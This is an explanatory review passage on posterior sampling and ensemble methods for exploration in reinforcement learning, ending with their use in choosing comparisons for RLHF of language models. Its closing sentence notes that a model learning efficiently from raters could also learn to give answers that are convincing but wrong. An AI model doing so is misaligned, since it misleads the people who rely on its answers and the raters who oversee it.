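The theorem also concerns Bayesian regret, so it assumes a correct prior. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has yet proved a worst-case regret bound for unmodified PSRL. Variants that add optimism have such bounds, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes them as a response to this limitation. Agrawal and colleagues proved a worst-case bound of H²√(SAT) for a method that samples values instead of models, a factor of H above the best possible rate.

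Boone and colleagues modify PSRL so that the agent uses the sampled MDP only to decide whether to explore. If the sampled MDP's optimal policy is also optimal according to the data so far, the agent exploits. Otherwise it follows a separate exploration policy chosen in advance, since the sampled MDP's optimal policy may gather information slowly. For any fixed MDP with a single optimal policy, the regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, provided the exploration policy can reach every relevant state and action.

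### Learned world models

All these results for PSRL assume exact posteriors and exact planning. An agent that plays a video game from the screen cannot keep a count for every possible image, let alone compute an optimal policy over all of them. Osband and Van Roy stress that small tables of states do not reasonably model most problems of interest. Theory now extends to some continuous problems. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026), for example, proves regret bounds that grow more slowly than time even when the state space is unbounded, but large environments still require approximations.

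In *Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sasso, Conserva and Rauber (2023) approximated posterior sampling for Atari games. One neural network compresses each screen into a short list of numbers, and another predicts the next list and the reward. The agent keeps a posterior only over the last layer of the prediction network, where the posterior is simple to calculate, and draws a new set of weights from it at regular intervals. It keeps training a single value network from one sample to the next instead of solving each sampled model from scratch.

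Sasso and colleagues tested the agent on 55 games, with a million steps per game. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional player scores 100%, its median score was 23%. DreamerV2, then a leading method that also learns a world model, scored 18%, and two methods based on randomized value functions scored 7% and 0%. But DreamerV2 had a higher mean score, 100% compared with 58%.

To check whether sampling helped, Sasso and colleagues replaced it with ε-greedy exploration in the same agent, and performance fell. In Freeway, a game with rare rewards, the sampling agent quickly found the optimal policy, while an ε-greedy agent that stopped exploring early settled on a worse one. When the agent keeps its value network, old plans can bias it against acting on a new sample. But agents that started with a fresh network each time did worse, even with four times as many training iterations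 per plan. The method remains weak when rewards are very sparse, which is when deep exploration matters most.

### Language models that carry out the steps

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, used language models to carry out the steps of PSRL. One model keeps a written summary of what the agent knows and how uncertain it is. Another reads the summary and writes one plausible hypothesis about the environment. A third chooses actions as if that hypothesis were true. The prompts include no explicit instruction to explore.

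This worked well in puzzles with a hidden answer. In one, the agent had eight attempts to find a three-digit code among 720 possibilities, with feedback on each digit. In another, it played Wordle, guessing a five-letter word in six attempts. The PSRL agent had lower regret than other language model agent designs when all of them used GPT-4o. In Wordle, even with a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, the best of the other designs showed no statistically significant improvement over PSRL with GPT-4o.

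Language models do not automatically sample from the right distribution, though. In a bandit problem with five actions, the agent often behaved almost greedily because the sampled hypotheses favored whichever action had succeeded most so far. Arumugam and Griffiths had to raise the randomness of the model's output above the usual setting to get exploration resembling Thompson sampling.

Random transitions were harder still. On a three-state version of RiverSwim, the agent failed with GPT-4o, with regret growing almost linearly. With o1-mini, its regret was on par with that of ordinary PSRL, but grew linearly again when a fourth state was added. The written hypotheses kept giving noticeable probability to impossible transitions, and the model choosing actions often planned badly even when the hypothesis was accurate. Both models date from 2024, and switching from GPT-4o to o1-mini was enough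 to solve the three-state problem, so newer models may not have these failures.

Like Thompson sampling, the agent also tends to avoid actions that cannot be optimal. Once it knows three letters of a Wordle answer, every word it samples contains them, so each guess tests at most two new letters. A person might instead enter a word that cannot be right in order to test five new letters. Arumugam and Griffiths also tried a language model version of information-directed sampling, which can make such guesses. It found the three-digit codes faster than PSRL.

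## Ensemble sampling and its use in neural networks and language models

Thompson sampling needs a random draw from the posterior, and nobody can compute such a draw exactly for a neural network of useful size. A network calculates its output from thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The output depends on the weights nonlinearly, so an exact calculation of their posterior would have to cover every possible setting of all the weights at once. The Laplace approximation works only if the posterior has a single peak, and its computing time grows with the square of the number of weights. Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, replaced the posterior with a small collection of models, an ensemble, which the agent can update quickly after every round:

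1. At the start, draw M models from the prior.
2. Pick one of the M models at random and take the action that is best in that model.
3. Observe the reward. Update every model on this reward plus some random noise, drawn separately for each model.
4. Go back to step 2.

All the models learn from the same data, but with different starting points and different noise. Their predictions become similar for actions the agent has tried often and continue to differ for other actions.

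### Why each model resembles a posterior draw

Suppose there is one unknown average reward, with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and each observed reward R has normal noise of variance 1. After n rewards, the posterior is normal with mean ΣR/(n+1) and variance 1/(n+1). A model in the ensemble starts from a prior draw θ₀ and adds its own noise w, also of variance 1, to each reward. Its estimate is

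(θ₀ + Σ(R + w)) / (n+1)

Both θ₀ and w have mean zero, so the estimate is centered on the posterior mean. The numerator contains n+1 independent random terms of variance 1, so the variance of the estimate is (n+1)/(n+1)² = 1/(n+1), the posterior variance. Each model is therefore an exact draw from the posterior.

Lu and Van Roy proved the same for linear rewards with any number of features. In the linear case, each model minimizes its squared errors on the noisy rewards plus a penalty for moving away from its initial weights. With a neural network, each model takes a few steps of gradient descent on the same objective, and the ensemble matches the posterior only approximately.

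Even in the linear case, the models match posterior samples exactly only if the sequence of actions is fixed in advance. In ensemble sampling, the agent uses the models to choose its actions, so a model's noise influences which data the agent collects next. The noise also stays in the models from round to round, whereas Thompson sampling draws a new sample each round. These dependencies made the method very hard to analyze.

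### Bootstrapped DQN and the first experiments

An agent that plays Atari games inspired ensemble sampling. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) modified DQN, a neural network that estimates each action's future reward from the screen and uses ε-greedy exploration. The modified network has ten output branches, called heads, on one shared network. The agent picks a head at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, which allows deep exploration. Across 49 games, the agent reached human-level scores 30% faster on average than DQN, with less than 20% more running time.

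Two variants of the agent, one that picked a new head at every step and one that followed the majority vote of the heads, failed on chains that require deep exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, Bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames but did not properly learn from the discovery. DQN found no reward in 200 million frames.

Osband and colleagues had planned to train each head on a different random part of the data, as the statistical bootstrap does. Heads that all trained on the same data did about as well, so the Atari agent used that method, which took less computation, and relied on random initial weights to keep the heads different. The researchers warned that this would not work in every setting. The noise in ensemble sampling is another source of differences between models.

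Lu and Van Roy tested ensemble sampling on problems with 100 actions, each a list of 100 numbers. When a single artificial neuron determined the average rewards, an ensemble of ten models had lower regret than the best-tuned ε-greedy agent, and an ensemble of 50 had regret orders of magnitude lower. When a network with 50 hidden neurons determined the rewards, a moderate number of models clearly beat ε-greedy, even when ε-greedy's exploration rate fell over time. Dropout, which produces random variation by switching off parts of a single network, did worse than ε-greedy. The true weights in these tests came from the agent's own prior, an advantage that an agent would rarely have in practice.

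### A flawed proof and its repairs

Lu and Van Roy also stated a theorem for linear rewards. Let Δ be the difference in average reward between the best and worst actions. According to the theorem, ensemble sampling loses at most εΔ more per round than Thompson sampling if

M ≥ (4A/ε²) × ln(4AT/ε³)

For a fixed ε, M grows only with log T. This matters because Thompson sampling in effect uses a new model every round, so an ensemble is useful only if it has far fewer models than there are rounds. With ten actions and ε = 0.1, however, the formula requires about 79,000 models for 10,000 rounds and about 98,000 for a million rounds. The permitted extra regret also grows in proportion to T when ε is fixed. Keeping it to order √T requires an ε of order 1/√T, and M must then grow roughly in proportion to T.

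The proof was also wrong. In *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022), Qin, Wen and colleagues, including Lu and Van Roy, traced the mistake to the final comparison with Thompson sampling. The earlier steps are meant to show that the share of models favoring each action is close to that action's posterior probability of being best, so the two methods would usually choose the same action given the same history. The final step adds up the regret of the actions that Thompson sampling would have chosen given the ensemble's history, and treats this total as Thompson sampling's own regret. But an agent that used Thompson sampling from the start would have taken different actions and seen different rewards. If the ensemble has collected uninformative data, Thompson sampling may do worse with those data than with its own.

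Qin and colleagues found a proof that does not compare two histories. They bounded the Bayesian regret of ensemble sampling by the information-theoretic bound for Thompson sampling plus a term that depends on how far the agent's action probabilities are from the posterior probabilities, given the data the agent itself collected. With A actions, M models and T rounds, this term is of order T√(A/M), ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends weakly on the number of actions. For the bound to grow at the same rate as Thompson sampling's, M has to be about AT/d, where d is the number of features. With 100 actions, ten features and 10,000 rounds, that is 100,000 models.

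In *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits*, Janz, Litvak and Szepesvári (2023) pointed out that an ensemble that grows in proportion to T defeats the purpose of the method. They proved that an ensemble size M of order d log T is enough for a regret of order (d log T)^(5/2)√T. Their bound holds with high probability in any fixed world, and the number of actions can be infinite. They made the noise larger and showed that the agent picks an optimistic model often enough, as in the older worst-case proofs for Thompson sampling, without trying to show that the ensemble resembles the posterior. Their proof needed a small change to the algorithm, a coin flip each round that decides the sign of the chosen model's noise.

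In *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (February 2026), Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári removed the coin flip and improved the regret bound to order d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithms, with M still of order d log T, matching the worst-case bound for Thompson sampling with a widened posterior. They also proved that M cannot be much smaller than d. If the possible actions form a ball, every action the agent takes is a combination of the M initial sets of weights, so the agent never explores any other direction. If M is at most d/2, at least half of the dimensions go unexplored, and in some problems the regret grows in proportion to T.

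In September, *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) reduced M to order d log d + d log log T while keeping the regret at d^(3/2)√T. The modified algorithm redraws the noise in all the models whenever the agent has gathered substantially more data in some direction, so the proof has to control the noise only between redraws. M now barely depends on T, since log log T rises only from 2.2 to 2.9 when T goes from ten thousand to a hundred million. In experiments, the algorithm used far fewer models than earlier ensembles and had about as much regret as existing randomized methods.

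These theorems describe how M must grow, but their constants are far too large to guide practice. The February theorem requires at least 2,000 × d × ln(T/δ) models, where δ sets the probability of failure. For ten features, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, this is about 276,000 models. Agents with neural networks typically use between ten and a hundred. The theorems also concern linear rewards, for which exact Thompson sampling takes little computation and an ensemble has no clear advantage. The evidence that small ensembles work for neural networks is experimental.

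### Epistemic neural networks

To explore well, an agent must distinguish uncertainty that more data would remove from uncertainty that would remain. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a drawing that some people might call a rabbit and others a duck. An ordinary network may give each label a probability of 50%, either because people disagree or because the network has had too little training. Predicting two people's labels at once separates the two cases. If people disagree at random, each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. If everyone would give the same label but the network has not yet learned which, "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" each have a probability of 50%.

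An epistemic neural network can represent this difference because it takes a second, random input z. If its output for the same drawing changes with z, more data could reduce the uncertainty. An ensemble is a special case in which z is a number from 1 to M that selects a model. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) applies the idea to reinforcement learning agents.

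Large ensembles require a lot of computation, so Osband and colleagues designed the epinet, a small network that attaches to an ordinary one. It takes z and some of the larger network's internal values as inputs, and its output is added to the larger network's output. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, while using fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's networks.

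In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), Osband, Asghari and colleagues attached an epinet to BERT, an early language model, to decide which training examples to label. By prioritizing examples whose predictions varied with z, the epinet's random input, they needed only half the labels to match a BERT model trained on the whole set. Choosing examples where the model gave the classes nearly equal probability helped less, because some of those examples are ambiguous however much data the model has.

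### Choosing which responses people compare

Labels are also expensive in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots. A person sees two responses to a prompt and chooses the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The two responses are usually random outputs of the language model. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent learns faster if it chooses the two responses deliberately.

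Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt. The agent used an ensemble of ten small reward networks to choose two of them by double Thompson sampling. It picked a network at random and took the response with that network's highest score, then repeated this until it got a different response. After 30 failed attempts, it chose the second response at random. Both responses in a pair therefore usually had some chance of being the best.

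Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that choosing pairs at random reached after 30,000. It also clearly beat the best method without uncertainty estimates. Infomax, which chose the pair on which the reward networks disagreed most, learned quickly at first but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept gathering information about responses already known to be poor. In all these tests, a reward model simulated the human raters, and the language model never changed. To answer a new prompt, the agent generated 100 responses and chose the one with the highest predicted reward.

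### Efficient exploration at scale

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, March 2026) extended this work to training the language model itself, a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. Van Roy and his coauthors belong to the Efficient Agent Team. For each prompt, the current language model writes 16 responses, and a reward model with 100 small heads scores them. Each head adds the outputs of two networks. One has fixed random weights, which keep the heads different from one another, and the other learns from the raters' choices. Together, the heads increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

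If a head scores two responses r and r′, its predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is e^r/(e^r + e^r′). The algorithm computes this probability for each head and each of the 120 possible pairs, then sends the raters the pair whose probability varies most across the heads. One prompt was to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

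This is essentially the infomax rule that performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. It uses an ensemble but does not act on a randomly drawn model, so it is not Thompson sampling. Asghari and colleagues call it information-directed exploration, but unlike information-directed sampling, it does not weigh information against regret. It may now work well partly because the language model keeps improving during training, so the algorithm has fewer poor responses to waste comparisons on.

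Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of training:

- Offline RLHF collects all the choices using responses from the initial language model, and only then trains.
- Periodic RLHF retrains after every 400 batches of 64 choices and uses the improved model to write the next responses.
- Online RLHF updates the reward model and the language model after every batch. The raters compare two of the 16 responses, picked at random.
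- Information-directed exploration adds the 100 heads to online RLHF and uses them to choose the pair.

Online RLHF improves on offline RLHF through continual updating, and information-directed exploration adds a further gain over online RLHF. Asghari and colleagues report that both gains are large but give a number only for the combination. Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 choices matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000, a tenfold gain that comes from both continual updating and exploration.

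Part of the gain from online updating came from a separate fix, which was to add a small positive constant, an "affirmative nudge", to every training signal. In the basic method, the signal for a response is its predicted probability of winning the comparison minus 1/2, so responses that are likely to lose get a negative signal. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, and the nudge prevented this.

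The experiment replaced human raters with a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The same simulator judged the final models on 1,000 new prompts. Asghari and colleagues used a simulator much larger than the Gemma model so that its preferences would be hard to learn, but real people may still choose differently. They also predict a 1,000-fold gain at a million choices. They extrapolated this figure from curves fitted to the measured results because the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts. A direct test would require a billion choices for offline RLHF.

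Other researchers now use similar methods. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of reward heads on a frozen language model, and *AERO* (2026) uses Thompson sampling to pick the first response in comparisons that need expensive feedback. Van Roy writes on his Stanford University page that Google products, which he does not name, use his team's technology to adapt language models to human feedback.

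In the abstract of a talk, *Exploration at Scale*, Van Roy calls it conceivable that efficient exploration and the growing volume of human interaction will enable "superhuman creativity". He and his co-authors wrote in the 2026 paper that efficient exploration should be "a cornerstone on the path to safe artificial superintelligence". They reason that more informative data would help AI systems learn the human preferences that should guide how those systems use their abilities.

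The Gemma experiment measures how many labels a model needs before simulated raters prefer its responses, so it does not test this claim about safety. Asghari and colleagues note that more informative data also help models learn new capabilities faster. A model that learns efficiently from raters' choices can also efficiently learn their mistakes, such as preferring answers that are convincing but wrong.
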